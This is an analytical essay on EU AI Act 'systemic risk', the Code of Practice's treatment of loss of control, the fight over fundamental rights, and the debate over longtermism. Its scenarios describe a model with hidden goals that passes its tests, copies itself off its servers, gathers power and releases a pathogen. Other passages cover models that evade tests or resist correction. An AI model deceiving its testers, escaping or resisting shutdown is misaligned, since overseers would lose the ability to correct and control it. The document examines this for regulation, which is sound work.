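| What is in danger | The financial system, and through it the economy | Rights, elections, health, minors and others | Health, safety, security, rights and society, with an effect on the EU market |
| How it spreads | From one institution to another | Among a platform's users | Into products built on the model |

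The Digital Services Act has no general definition of systemic risk. It lists illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, threats to elections and public security, and harm to public health, minors and well-being. A Commission study of Russian disinformation, which Kutterer describes, suggested that the more dangerous a piece of content is, the smaller the audience it needs to pose a systemic risk. This rule would suit catastrophic AI risk well, because a sufficiently dangerous model could qualify even if hardly anyone used it, but the AI Act's definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) contains no such trade-off between danger and reach.

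The AI Act and the platform law can both apply to one company. Hacker and colleagues report that the Commission was considering whether to designate ChatGPT's search service as a very large platform or search engine. Designation would require OpenAI to assess the service's effects on, for example, elections and children's well-being. Because this would overlap with the AI Act, a model built into such a service is presumed under Recital 118 to meet the AI Act's corresponding duties. The presumption does not apply if the model turns out to pose significant systemic risks that the platform law does not cover. Loss of control is probably such a risk, because the platform law's list concerns what a service does to its users and to public life. An assessment under that law should therefore not excuse OpenAI from considering whether it could lose control of a model.

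### A loss-of-control scenario

Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 operations and sells access to it in the EU. The model has goals that the company did not intend, but it behaves well in tests. While running on the company's servers, it copies itself to computers elsewhere. It spends several months acquiring money and influence, then releases a pathogen that kills everyone.

| What the law requires | Is it met? | Why |
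|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | Yes | It can do many tasks, and the company has placed it on the market |
| High-impact capabilities | Presumed | Its training took ten times the threshold |
| A risk specific to those capabilities | Yes | Weaker models could not carry out the plan |
| A significant impact on the EU market | Yes | There would be no market left |
| Negative effects on health, safety or society | Yes | Everyone dies |
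| Effects that are actual or reasonably foreseeable | Disputed | Nothing like it has happened, but Recital 110 mentions control and self-copying |
| A risk that can spread at scale across the value chain | Doubtful | No customer or product plays any part |

The company might argue that the outcome is too speculative to be reasonably foreseeable. This would be difficult for a developer whose chief executive has publicly warned of such outcomes, and easier for one that has always dismissed them. Recital 110 would weaken the argument in both cases, because it shows that legislators had problems of control in mind.

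The value chain is harder to reconcile with these examples. The pathogen reaches people through the air, and the model reaches other computers through a security flaw. Neither passes from the developer to a company that builds on the model and then to that company's customers.

The AI Office could reply that the definition requires only that the risk "can be" propagated. Because the company sells the model, every product built on it has the same unwanted goals, and the trouble could have started in any of them. This is FLI's old argument about a single point of failure. The Office could also say that Recital 110 would make little sense if the definition excluded a model that copies itself. A court would probably accept one of these replies, since it interprets articles in light of their purpose, but that would stretch a phrase about supply chains to cover something that can happen without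 a supply chain.

Misuse fits the phrase much better. If a customer pays for access to the model and uses it to design the same pathogen, the harm has passed from developer to user. Thousands of other customers could do the same, which also satisfies "at scale".

The definition fits worst if the model escapes before the company releases it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes the exception in Article 3(63) for models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Such a model would not legally be a general-purpose AI model, so the question of systemic risk might never arise.

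### What the definition leaves out

Article 3(2) of the Act defines risk as a combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. For systemic risk, Article 3(65) adds that the impact must be significant, but it does not distinguish degrees of severity above that minimum, so a disinformation campaign that distorts one election and human extinction can both be systemic risks. The largest events Recital 110 describes are chain reactions affecting up to "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community".

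If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all of the EU's inhabitants, about 450 million people, the expected number of deaths is 45,000, the same as for an accident that is certain to kill 45,000. Many people would still think the first more urgent to prevent, because nobody would survive to rebuild. Others would object that the 1 in 10,000 is a guess. The definition does not help with either argument, since it includes no method for estimating a very small probability and no threshold below which one can be ignored.

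The negotiators also left irreversibility out of the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, although the later Code of Practice mentions it. Extinction is the clearest case of irreversible harm. After comparing definitions from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, Hacker and colleagues propose four features of a systemic risk: the scale of the damage, harm to a group beyond the sum of individual harms, the possibility that the damage cannot be undone, and complexity that lets it spread unpredictably.

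Hacker and colleagues want to broaden the definition by dropping the market condition and the restriction to the most advanced models. They also object that a model can stop counting as one of the most advanced when a competitor releases a better one, even though it can still do as much damage. This applies to catastrophic risk too, since a model that can help make a pathogen does not become harmless when a stronger one appears. The fixed compute threshold of 10^25 limits this problem in practice, because the compute used to train a model never falls. But a broader definition could cover many more models and harms, leaving the AI Office's staff less time for the few models that might cause a catastrophe.

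Carey argues that legislators did not know what general-purpose AI might do, and that they wrote this uncertainty into the law as "systemic risk" instead of resolving it. The threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations does not specify which harms they had in mind. The drafters of the Code of Practice and the companies that carry out the assessments must decide that, and they may favour dangers they can measure. Carey also notes that the duties fall on models, while the systems built on them often have only transparency duties. This matters for loss of control, because a model may become dangerous only when somebody gives it tools, money or access to other computers.

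But the uncertainty was real. In 2023 nobody could have written a complete list of what these models would be able to do by 2026, and an outdated list would have let companies ignore whatever was missing from it. Carey accepts that legislators wanted a flexible category for this reason. As an example of a more precise approach, the same article describes EU fishing rules that set the mesh size of nets so that small fish could escape. Experts later questioned whether even this precise rule was right, because removing the large fish left a poorer genetic stock.

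The open category also helped the advocates because the negotiators did not have to vote in December 2023 on whether AI might escape human control. If they had, many would probably have said no, or that it was not a matter for this law. The drafters of the Code could still include the risk later. Carey would answer that companies cannot plan for duties they cannot predict. The open category can also work against the advocates. A company that considers loss of control far-fetched can say that it is not reasonably foreseeable, and Article 3(65) alone would not prove the company wrong.

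## Loss of control in the Code of Practice

The legislators who put "systemic risk" into the AI Act largely left it to the voluntary Code of Practice to name particular dangers. The AI Office chose 13 independent experts to write the code. Nine of them worked on the Safety and Security chapter, which covers systemic risk.

The best known of the nine was Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who had signed the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) 2023 letter calling for a pause in training. He chaired the group on technical safeguards, Matthias Samwald the group on risk assessment, and Marietje Schaake, a former MEP, the group on governance. So at least one person who had publicly warned of extinction was helping to write guidance on EU law, but he could not write it as he chose. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the AI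 Office received 427 submissions before the drafting began, then 354 and 336 more in surveys on the first two drafts. The experts also met AI companies, member states and members of Parliament.

### How the list of risks changed

The experts' first draft, which the law firm DLA Piper summarises, listed six systemic risks. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed five, and the final version listed four.

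| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber offence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes, as "loss of human oversight" | Yes |
| AI that automates AI research | Yes | Part of loss of human oversight | A possible cause of loss of control |
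| Large-scale discrimination | Yes | Yes, if illegal | No |

In the second draft, the experts explained how they chose the risks. They considered whether a harm could happen quickly, set off other harms, be hard to reverse, or result from the actions of a few people. They also considered whether major international documents recognised the risk, and whether a company could assess it by studying its own model. Carey had worried that the drafters would favour dangers they could measure, and the last criterion shows that measurability did count. That criterion probably favoured weapons and hacking, which a company can test for before release, over harms that depend on how thousands of customers use a model.

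The third draft took discrimination off the main list of risks, a change the Center for Democracy and Technology criticised in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025).

The experts also doubted whether the list belonged in a voluntary code. In December 2024, they noted that "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that don't sign the Code. They therefore suggested that some of the list might fit better in the AI Office's guidelines, but the list stayed in the Code.

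### What "loss of control" means

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines the four risks as follows:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** a model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier to develop or more destructive.
- **Loss of control:** "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables sophisticated, large-scale cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
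- **Harmful manipulation:** a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The definition of loss of control then lists possible causes. The model may have unintended goals or values, deceive people, copy or improve itself, resist changes to its goals, seek power, or build other AI by itself. All of these come from research on how AI might escape human control. Parliament had wanted the Act to require corrigibility. Under the Code, companies must instead look for resistance to correction, but the law does not forbid it.

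The second draft tied loss of control to threats to public safety or to other systemic risks. The final definition does not mention resulting harm, so it covers both a model that engineers cannot shut down for an afternoon and one that kills everyone. The word "extinction" does not appear in the chapter. This was mostly an advantage for advocates worried about extinction, because a company cannot avoid assessing loss of control by disputing what would follow from it.

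The chapter also invokes the precautionary principle, which is established in EU law and lets authorities act against a serious danger before the science is complete. Under one of the chapter's recitals, the principle matters particularly for systemic risks that companies cannot yet fully assess for lack of good data. Loss of control is an obvious example.

### A longer list from the research literature

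While the experts were drafting, Risto Uuk of FLI was leading another attempt to specify what "systemic risk" covers. He and seven co-authors published *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* eight days after the first draft of the Code, hoping it would help the EU choose which risks to prioritise.

The researchers searched three academic databases for work on AI that used phrases such as "systemic risk", "societal harm", "catastrophic risk" and "existential risk", and found 1,781 documents. Three reviewers independently read the titles and abstracts, settled disagreements by discussion, and kept 86. The team used these to identify 13 categories of risk and 50 sources of risk, such as opaque neural networks and unclear responsibility.

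Loss of control is one of the 13 categories, and nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons fall under another. The rest include damage to the environment, economic disruption, discrimination, concentration of power and harm to animals. Uuk's team produced a much broader list than the Code's and gave environmental harm the same standing as loss of control, even though Uuk worked for an organisation founded to reduce existential risk and searching for that phrase made papers about it more likely to turn up.

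Uuk and his co-authors arranged the categories alphabetically and deliberately did not judge whether any of the risks was plausible. A regulator can therefore use their broad list to check for omissions, but not to decide which risks every company must assess. The team also concluded that systemic risks tend to build up gradually, whereas the Code's experts had treated speed as a reason to include a risk.

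The Code also requires a company to look for risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter's examples include privacy, the environment and concentration of power. But the company itself then decides whether any of these is a systemic risk from its model.

### One model, from training to release

Suppose a company that has signed the chapter is training a general-purpose model that can write and run code for days without help. The model will pass the threshold of 10^25 operations, so the company notifies the Commission. Within four weeks of notifying, and at least two weeks before release, the company must finalise a safety framework, which sets out how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. As training continues, it runs quick tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as each time total computation doubles.

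Before releasing a model, the company does a full assessment, which starts with identifying the risks. It must include all four specified risks, however unlikely it thinks they are. It then writes scenarios for each one. For loss of control, one scenario might be that the model copies itself to a rented computer while repairing a fault on the company's servers, and the copy keeps running after the company shuts down the original.

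Next the company evaluates the model. It might build a simulated network, give the model routine work there, and count how often it copies itself out of the network. According to the chapter, 20 working days is long enough to prepare, run and analyse most evaluations. The testers may need a version with few safeguards, because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may look less capable than it is. They must also use the best available methods to stop the model from deceiving them, for instance if it notices the test and performs badly on purpose.

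Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one already accepted as safe or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. The company then estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. The estimate does not have to be a number, and a rating such as "moderate" can be enough.

To decide whether the risk is acceptable, the company compares the results with criteria in its framework. For the four specified risks, these must include measurable levels of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached. Suppose the company has decided that it would be unacceptable for the model to copy itself out in more than 10 of 100 attempts. The chapter also requires a safety margin, because the tests may have missed something. The company therefore lowers the limit to 5. If the model succeeds 7 times, it is within the original limit but above the lower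 one, so the company can't proceed yet.

The company now has to reduce the risk. It could filter the training data, monitor what the model does, or give access only to vetted users. Suppose it retrains the model to stay within the network and repeats the assessment. This time the model copies itself out of the network twice, and the company may release it. The lower score is reassuring only if the model has become safer and has not just learned to recognise the test.

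The company must send the AI Office a report by the day of release, but it does not need the office's approval. In the report, the company must justify its decision to release the model, describe the tests, include at least five random samples from each one, and explain what would make the justification invalid. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 working days later, provided it promptly sends a shorter one. The company normally has to update the report every six months if the model is among its most capable.

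If the model later copies itself to an outside computer in a serious security breach, the company must report this within five days of learning that the model was involved. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death.

The company must also protect the model from theft. It must consider attacks by a group of about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend, as well as threats from insiders. The chapter's definition of insiders includes AI models, so the company must also guard against the model copying itself out of the company's systems without permission.

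### What outside experts wanted

Uuk also led a survey of experts on measures like these, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, which came out the same day as the Code's first draft. His team collected measures from the literature and narrowed a list of 37 to 27 with the help of a workshop at an AI safety conference in California. They then asked 76 experts whether each measure would reduce each of four kinds of risk, none of which was loss of control.

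At least 91% of the experts thought each measure was technically feasible. The table compares some of the most popular measures with the final chapter. The percentages are ranges because agreement differed between the four kinds of risk.

| Measure | Experts who agreed it would work | Final chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% | Incident reports required, with deadlines |
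| Assessing risks before release | 70–86% | Required |
| Outside audits before release | 62–87% | Outside testing required, with two exceptions |
| Protecting whistleblowers | 66–75% | Not retaliating is an example of a healthy risk culture |
| Limits on risk set by a third party | 51–78% | Each company sets its own |

The chapter follows the experts' preferences on reporting and testing, but departs from them where a company would have to give up more control. The second draft had a separate commitment on whistleblower protection, which the final version does not. When the final Code came out, the experts who wrote the chapter said that legal protection for whistleblowers was still too limited and asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated reporting channel.

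The survey is weaker evidence than its percentages suggest. Three of its six authors worked for FLI, which had lobbied for strict rules. Another author, Rishi Bommasani, was a vice-chair of the Code's group on transparency and copyright, though according to a note in the survey, the research began before that work and was unrelated to it. Only 7.9% of the respondents, about six people, came from industry, while 39.5% came from non-profits. Respondents were also asked to assume that companies were legally required to carry out each measure, did so well, and were overseen by a competent regulator.

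### Who signed

Euronews reported on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. A European Commission list from April 2026 had 28 names. By September 2026, the list in the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 21, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. None of the companies dropped from the list since April was a leading developer. Most signatories are too small for the safety chapter to matter to them. The experts who wrote the chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties.

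Meta refused to sign. According to Euronews, it thought the Code would hold back innovation and saw Europe as "heading down the wrong path". TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was among the first signatories. None has joined since. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, which deals with models escaping human control, and called the chapters on transparency and copyright "overreach".

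The Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs the Code, but signing changes how the company shows that it meets them. The European Commission checks mainly whether signatories keep to the Code, while Meta, which did not sign, has to prove by other means that it assesses and reduces systemic risks. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. However, following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act, as the experts stated in their second and third drafts.

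### A protein model outside the rules

Biological weapons come under the first of the Code's four risks, but a company has to assess that risk only if its model is general-purpose. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) is about ESM3, a model that designs proteins. The user supplies part of a protein's sequence, shape or function, and ESM3 fills in the rest. This could speed up vaccine development, but it might also help someone design a pathogen that existing vaccines do not stop. Anyone can download the smallest version. The developer, EvolutionaryScale, keeps the two larger ones on its own servers and filters requests to them.

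The paper divides a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the pathogen, and concludes that ESM3 could make four of them easier. Because an attacker has to succeed at every step, these gains multiply. If the chance of success at each step is 50%, the chance of completing all seven is 0.5^7, or about 0.8%. If the chance rises to 75% at four of the steps, the overall chance becomes 0.75^4 × 0.5^3, or about 4%, roughly five times as high.

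The real effect could be much smaller. The paper acknowledges that the ratings of the four steps are subjective. Getting materials and a laboratory also remains hard. The paper cites other researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real risk.

Even if ESM3 is dangerous, its developer probably has no duties under Article 55, because the model produces proteins and so probably does not count as general-purpose. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission argues that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and so gives it an unusually wide range of abilities. Its examples of models that do not qualify include ones trained to model the weather or physical systems.

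The Act itself leaves more room to count a biology model as general-purpose. Under Recital 98, a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale. The smallest ESM3 model has 1.4 billion parameters. The Act's criteria for designating a model as having systemic risk even mention biological sequences. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) had counted a biology model as general-purpose if it had many uses within its field, in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, which predates the guidelines. Three of them later worked on the ESM3 paper.

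The paper's figure for the smallest version's computing power, 1.07 × 10^24 operations, probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token, or unit of training data. For the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens that the paper mentions, this gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 operations. The paper's figure is ten times the guidelines' threshold, but if it does belong to the largest version, the smallest version, which anyone can download, falls below the threshold. Dropping the language requirement would then not be enough to include it.

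The quickest remedy proposed in the paper is for the Commission to interpret "general-purpose" more broadly and designate ESM3 as posing a systemic risk, which it can do even for a model below the 10^25 threshold. The Commission could also revise its guidelines, which are not binding. Legislators could amend the Act so that a model can be classed as a systemic risk without being general-purpose, or bring biological models under the EU's export controls, although export controls would not stop misuse inside the EU.

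There is a reasonable case for the present boundary. If every model with many uses in one science counted as general-purpose, many harmless research tools would face paperwork meant for a handful of large companies. Much of the chapter would also be irrelevant to ESM3, which could not plausibly take control of anything. But the boundary depends on how many kinds of work a model can do, so it could exclude a narrow model that does one very dangerous thing well.

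### How much clearer the rules became

Article 3(65) left open whether loss of control is a reasonably foreseeable risk, but companies that signed the Code can no longer leave it out on the ground that it is not. The Code also sets out what they must test, what they must report and when. Meta, which did not sign, could still argue that the risk is not reasonably foreseeable, but it would have to explain why most of its competitors assess it.

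The Code leaves each company to decide how much risk is acceptable. In the example, the company itself chose the limit of 10 escapes in 100 attempts, and a competitor could choose 20 if it could justify the figure to the AI Office. The second draft called for companies to define their levels, where possible, on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories", but the final chapter omits this.

Gipiškis and colleagues had called deciding whether a risk is acceptable the hardest step in the safety engineering of general-purpose models, because it requires moral as well as technical judgment. Since there was no approved threshold, they thought a company should find out what society would accept rather than decide alone. The Code only requires a company to describe whether governments and other outsiders influence its decision to proceed.

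There was no agreed way to measure loss of control in 2025, so the experts could have picked the wrong common limit, which might have been worse than having none. They expected the Code to change and suggested reviewing it about every two years. Requiring companies to justify their own limits at least lets the AI Office compare and challenge those limits.

In 2026, companies and officials were still working out what parts of the chapter meant. The signatories set up a taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. At its third meeting, it discussed how to forecast when models will reach higher levels of risk and how to identify harmful manipulation, according to *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, by the civil society project CADE. In October, the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report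 on how to interpret one of the ten commitments, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The report concentrates on the first of that commitment's three measures because it needed the most clarification.

Loss of control is likely to stay less clear than the other three risks. The chapter requires companies to define their risk levels mainly by what a model can do. That works fairly well for weapons, where testers can measure how much a model helps a novice. But whether people lose control of a model also depends on what it tends to do when nobody is watching, which is hard to reproduce in a test.

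## The dispute over fundamental rights

Article 3(65) mentions public safety and fundamental rights in the same sentence, so people who feared extinction and people who worried about discrimination could easily both use the term "systemic risk" while it remained general. In March 2025, the experts drafting the Code of Practice had to decide which risks every company must assess, and they kept loss of control on the list but removed discrimination.

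### What the third draft changed

The third draft of the Code, which the European Commission published on 11 March 2025, had two lists of risks. Companies had to assess the four risks on the first list, and the same four appeared in the final Code. The second list, "for potential consideration", included risks to non-discrimination, privacy, free expression and democratic processes, along with child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. It also included major accidents and risks to critical infrastructure, so the experts had not put every safety risk ahead of every right.

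*Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a brief for a Brussels think tank, points out that the second draft also had two lists. In that draft, however, illegal large-scale discrimination was on the compulsory list.

Critics soon complained that assessing risks to rights had become "entirely voluntary". This was a slight exaggeration, because a company still had to assess any other systemic risk it could reasonably foresee from its model, provided the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. However, in a note on the changes, the experts referred to additional risks that companies "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future".

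Suppose a company's new model gives lower scores to job applications written in a minority dialect. Under the second draft, the company had to assess the risk of such discrimination if it was illegal and large-scale. Under the third, it could argue that older models do the same thing, so the problem is not specific to advanced capabilities and needs no assessment.

### The negotiators' letter

On 25 March, eight people who had negotiated the Act wrote to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen. They came from left and right, and included Brando Benifei, Axel Voss, Kim van Sparrentak and Carme Artigas, who had represented the Council during Spain's presidency. Meyer (2025) published the letter in full in *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*. The signatories told Virkkunen that "this was never the intention" of their agreement, and that narrowing a law through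 a code of practice was "dangerous, undemocratic". They wanted the Commission to reject the Code if necessary.

The signatories argued that the experts had confused which models the law covers with what the providers of those models must assess. A model can qualify through its capabilities or its reach. The signatories thought the law clearly required the provider of such a model to assess risks to health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society, just as the largest platforms must under the Digital Services Act.

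The definition of systemic risk weakens this argument because it opens by describing a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The signatories did not quote those words, although they had agreed to them 15 months earlier. Hacker and colleagues, who would have preferred a broader definition, had also concluded that the law as written requires a link to advanced capabilities. But Recital 110 mentions harmful bias and discrimination, which suggests that legislators expected at least some cases to qualify as systemic risks.

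The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, objected to the experts' reading but also argued that discrimination could pass their test. It cited research on African American English which found that larger models understood the dialect better but could be more prejudiced against people who used it. If so, the prejudice grows with a model's capabilities, as the experts' test requires.

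Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, used the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to show what the narrow reading could lead to. According to its developer, R1 was trained with too little computation to cross the Act's threshold, but the Commission could still designate it because of, for example, its number of users. Under the third draft, the developer could then have signed the Code without addressing harmful bias or disinformation. It could have ignored harms that came from the model's wide reach, even though that reach was the reason the law covered the model. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues added that such harms were not "theoretical or long-term existential risks" but were already happening.

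Benifei thought American pressure might explain the change. JD Vance, the US vice-president, had warned European governments in February against tightening rules on American technology companies. Benifei told Meyer that it would be naive to expect such concessions to satisfy the Trump administration, "because it would never be enough". The timing fits Benifei's explanation, but the experts had given other reasons for the change.

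### The experts' reasons

One reason was the legal definition. Another was that the risks they had moved were better dealt with by other rules, including the Act's rules on AI systems, the EU's data protection law and its two main laws on large platforms.

CDT found gaps in each of these laws. In the example of the job applications, a company that sells CV-sorting software built on the model must manage risks to fundamental rights. But this duty covers only risks that the company can reduce through the design of its software or by giving users information, and the company cannot retrain somebody else's model. A travel assistant built on the same model would probably not be high-risk, so the duty would not apply to it. Data protection law covers only personal data, and regulators decide case by case whether it applies to a model. The Digital Services Act requires only the largest platforms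 and search engines to assess risks to rights, and the Digital Markets Act requires no such assessment.

The gap has since grown, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules that the experts had counted on.

The experts also wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. In another letter to Virkkunen, *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), a group of organisations and academics replied that only one of the frameworks the experts had mentioned seriously addressed human rights and child sexual abuse material. Meta and Google, for example, had left bias and discrimination out of theirs. If the experts started from existing company practice, they were likely to end up with the risks that companies had chosen to write about.

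The signatories also objected on practical grounds that outside assessors would examine only the risks a company had itself identified. If the company left out discrimination, nobody would be obliged to check whether the omission was justified.

### What the final text restored

The experts changed the text again before the European Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025.

| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
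|---|---|---|
| Loss of control and the other three listed risks | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Looking for risks to rights and democracy | "For potential consideration" | Compulsory, starting from a list of examples |
| Assessing such a risk in full | Only if foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities | Only if the company finds that it is systemic, which still requires that link |
| Measurable levels of risk | Required for the four listed risks | Required for the four; other criteria possible for the rest |
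| A model's reach | Not among the features of a systemic risk | One of the features to consider |

A company must now consider fundamental rights when it compiles its initial list of risks. It must draw on examples that include non-discrimination, democratic processes and child sexual abuse material. The experts also added two possible sources of systemic risk: capabilities that could cause persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights, and a model's disregard for those rights.

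The company in the example therefore has to consider discrimination, look at the evidence and record how it decided. It may go no further if it concludes that older models are just as biased, an option it does not have for loss of control.

The final Code keeps the four specified risks in a separate list with stricter rules, so Torchio and Goodger were only partly right when they welcomed it for no longer distinguishing between systemic risks. Their recommendations reflect the remaining distinction, since they ask the AI Office to add discrimination to the appendix in a later revision.

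The experts had not changed their minds about the law. In a statement released with the final text, those responsible for the safety chapter asked the Commission to state clearly that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that Benifei said he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. But Benifei also joined Voss, van Sparrentak and other MEPs in complaining that the Code still narrowed the Act, and that most AI companies had reportedly received the full final draft while Parliament was not consulted. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the human rights group WITNESS called the Code more balanced than its earlier drafts but still thought that companies' interests had come first.

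### Did talk of extinction help the industry?

Some critics think the trouble began well before the Code. In April 2026 AlgorithmWatch published *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, by its head of journalism, Kayser-Bril (2026). Kayser-Bril compares AI companies with American tobacco companies, which responded to evidence of harm in the 1950s by calling for more research, and argues that by drawing attention to future harm, AI executives make discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggest that only the people who build these systems can control them.

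Kayser-Bril notes that Elon Musk and other executives signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause in training, but none of them paused. Official American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 had not listed the collapse of society among AI's risks. In September 2023, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. Moments later, she praised voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up.

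This evidence is circumstantial. Kayser-Bril does not claim to have found a plan, and suggests that the executives probably just noticed that the story worked. The pause letter also came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which does not develop AI and spent that year asking the EU for binding rules. If the story was meant to prevent regulation, it failed in the EU, where negotiators agreed on legal duties for the most capable models three months after von der Leyen's speech.

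The companies' lobbying in Brussels also fits the argument badly. Microsoft told negotiators in 2023 that risks mostly depended on how people used a model, whereas the fear of losing control is about the model itself. Torchio and Goodger report that, during the drafting of the Code, industry strongly opposed strict measures on both copyright and risk, and that companies repeatedly said they might not sign. The US administration helped them, and according to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, they had privileged access to the Commission. Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally* reports that industry bodies found the outside risk assessments in the third draft "burdensome", though these were a check on loss of control as much as on any other risk.

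Not every company liked the compulsory list either. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, Hugging Face repeated earlier concerns about the selected risks and wanted the Code to leave room for "risks that present more immediate concerns".

None of this proves that the warnings were sincere, since a company can warn of extinction in public and lobby against regulation in private. The third draft also supports a weaker version of Kayser-Bril's argument. Several leading companies had already written voluntary frameworks that covered weapons, hacking and autonomous models but hardly mentioned rights. The experts built on those frameworks to make compliance easier, so the companies' choice of subjects influenced what the EU made compulsory, which could happen even if every company was sincere.

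### What the two sides both wanted

Fenner found that traditional digital rights groups and newer AI groups in Brussels disagreed about which risks mattered most. They sometimes agreed about the rules, however. The Future Society and Pour Demain, which both work on extreme risks, signed *Civil society's urgent warning* alongside the Ada Lovelace Institute, the free speech group ARTICLE 19 and the children's rights group 5Rights. The signatories wanted rights added to the compulsory list but did not ask for loss of control to be removed.

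CDT also praised much of what the experts had designed for extreme risks, including the requirement that a company say in advance what level of risk it would find unacceptable, and the outside assessment before release. But it complained that neither would protect fundamental rights. Torchio and Goodger, who thank experts from Pour Demain and FLI for their contributions, want discrimination added to the Code, protection for whistleblowers restored, and interim reports sent to the AI Office before a model's release, which could reveal that the model is biased or dangerous.

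The two sides can agree only up to a point because the AI Office has limited staff. Each additional compulsory risk gives officials more reports to check, and checking a company's tests for bias leaves them less time to check whether its model can copy itself. The experts who wrote the safety chapter thought the office's AI safety unit should grow to 100 people. A larger staff would reduce the two sides' competition for officials' time.

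### The case against longtermism

The CEPS article of January 2024 criticizes longtermists, mainly for their approach to discounting. Governments normally give a future harm less weight than the same harm today, partly because it may never happen. According to the article, longtermists want a discount rate of zero, so that the interests of the many people who might live in the future outweigh the interests of people alive today.

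The discount rate matters a great deal over long periods. At 3% a year, €100 of harm counts as about €74 if it is ten years away and about 27 cents if it is two hundred years away. At zero, it counts as €100 in both cases.

This is a reasonable objection to making rules for the sake of people centuries from now. It is much weaker if the danger is ten years away, because even at a 3% annual discount rate, about three-quarters of the harm still counts. People alive today also have a reason to avoid being killed, whatever they think about future generations. CEPS would reply that such a catastrophe is unlikely even within ten years, but that is a dispute about probability and doesn't depend on longtermism.

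CEPS also accuses longtermists of overlooking other threats that AI might help to prevent, such as pandemics and climate change. It says they treat survival as the only goal, when people also need education, work and healthy ecosystems. These points would make a good argument against stopping AI altogether, but the article goes too far when it claims that longtermists want "the opposite of an AI Act". FLI had spent more than two years trying to strengthen the Act, and in the same month the article appeared, The Future Society urged governments to approve it.

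### Does one fear push out the other?

CEPS and Kayser-Bril suggest that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which the journal PNAS published in 2025.

Researchers ran three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others about its present effects on society, and others about its benefits. The researchers then asked them how worried they were about various risks. If talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as bias and disinformation, those who read about catastrophe should have been less worried about these harms.

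The headlines made participants more worried about catastrophe, but their concern about immediate harms stayed about the same. In general, they were much more worried about immediate harms than about extinction.

This is good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction argument, in which a person has a fixed amount of worry to divide between dangers. But the participants read only a few headlines, rather than living through years of news coverage, and none came from the EU's member states.

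The experiments also cannot show how legislators behave. Members of the public can worry more about catastrophe without worrying less about anything else, but committees have limited meeting time and negotiators can insist on only a few points. An MEP who cares about discrimination as much as ever might still give up a safeguard against it to keep another provision. To find out whether this happens, researchers would need to study agendas, amendments and negotiators' trades rather than attitudes.

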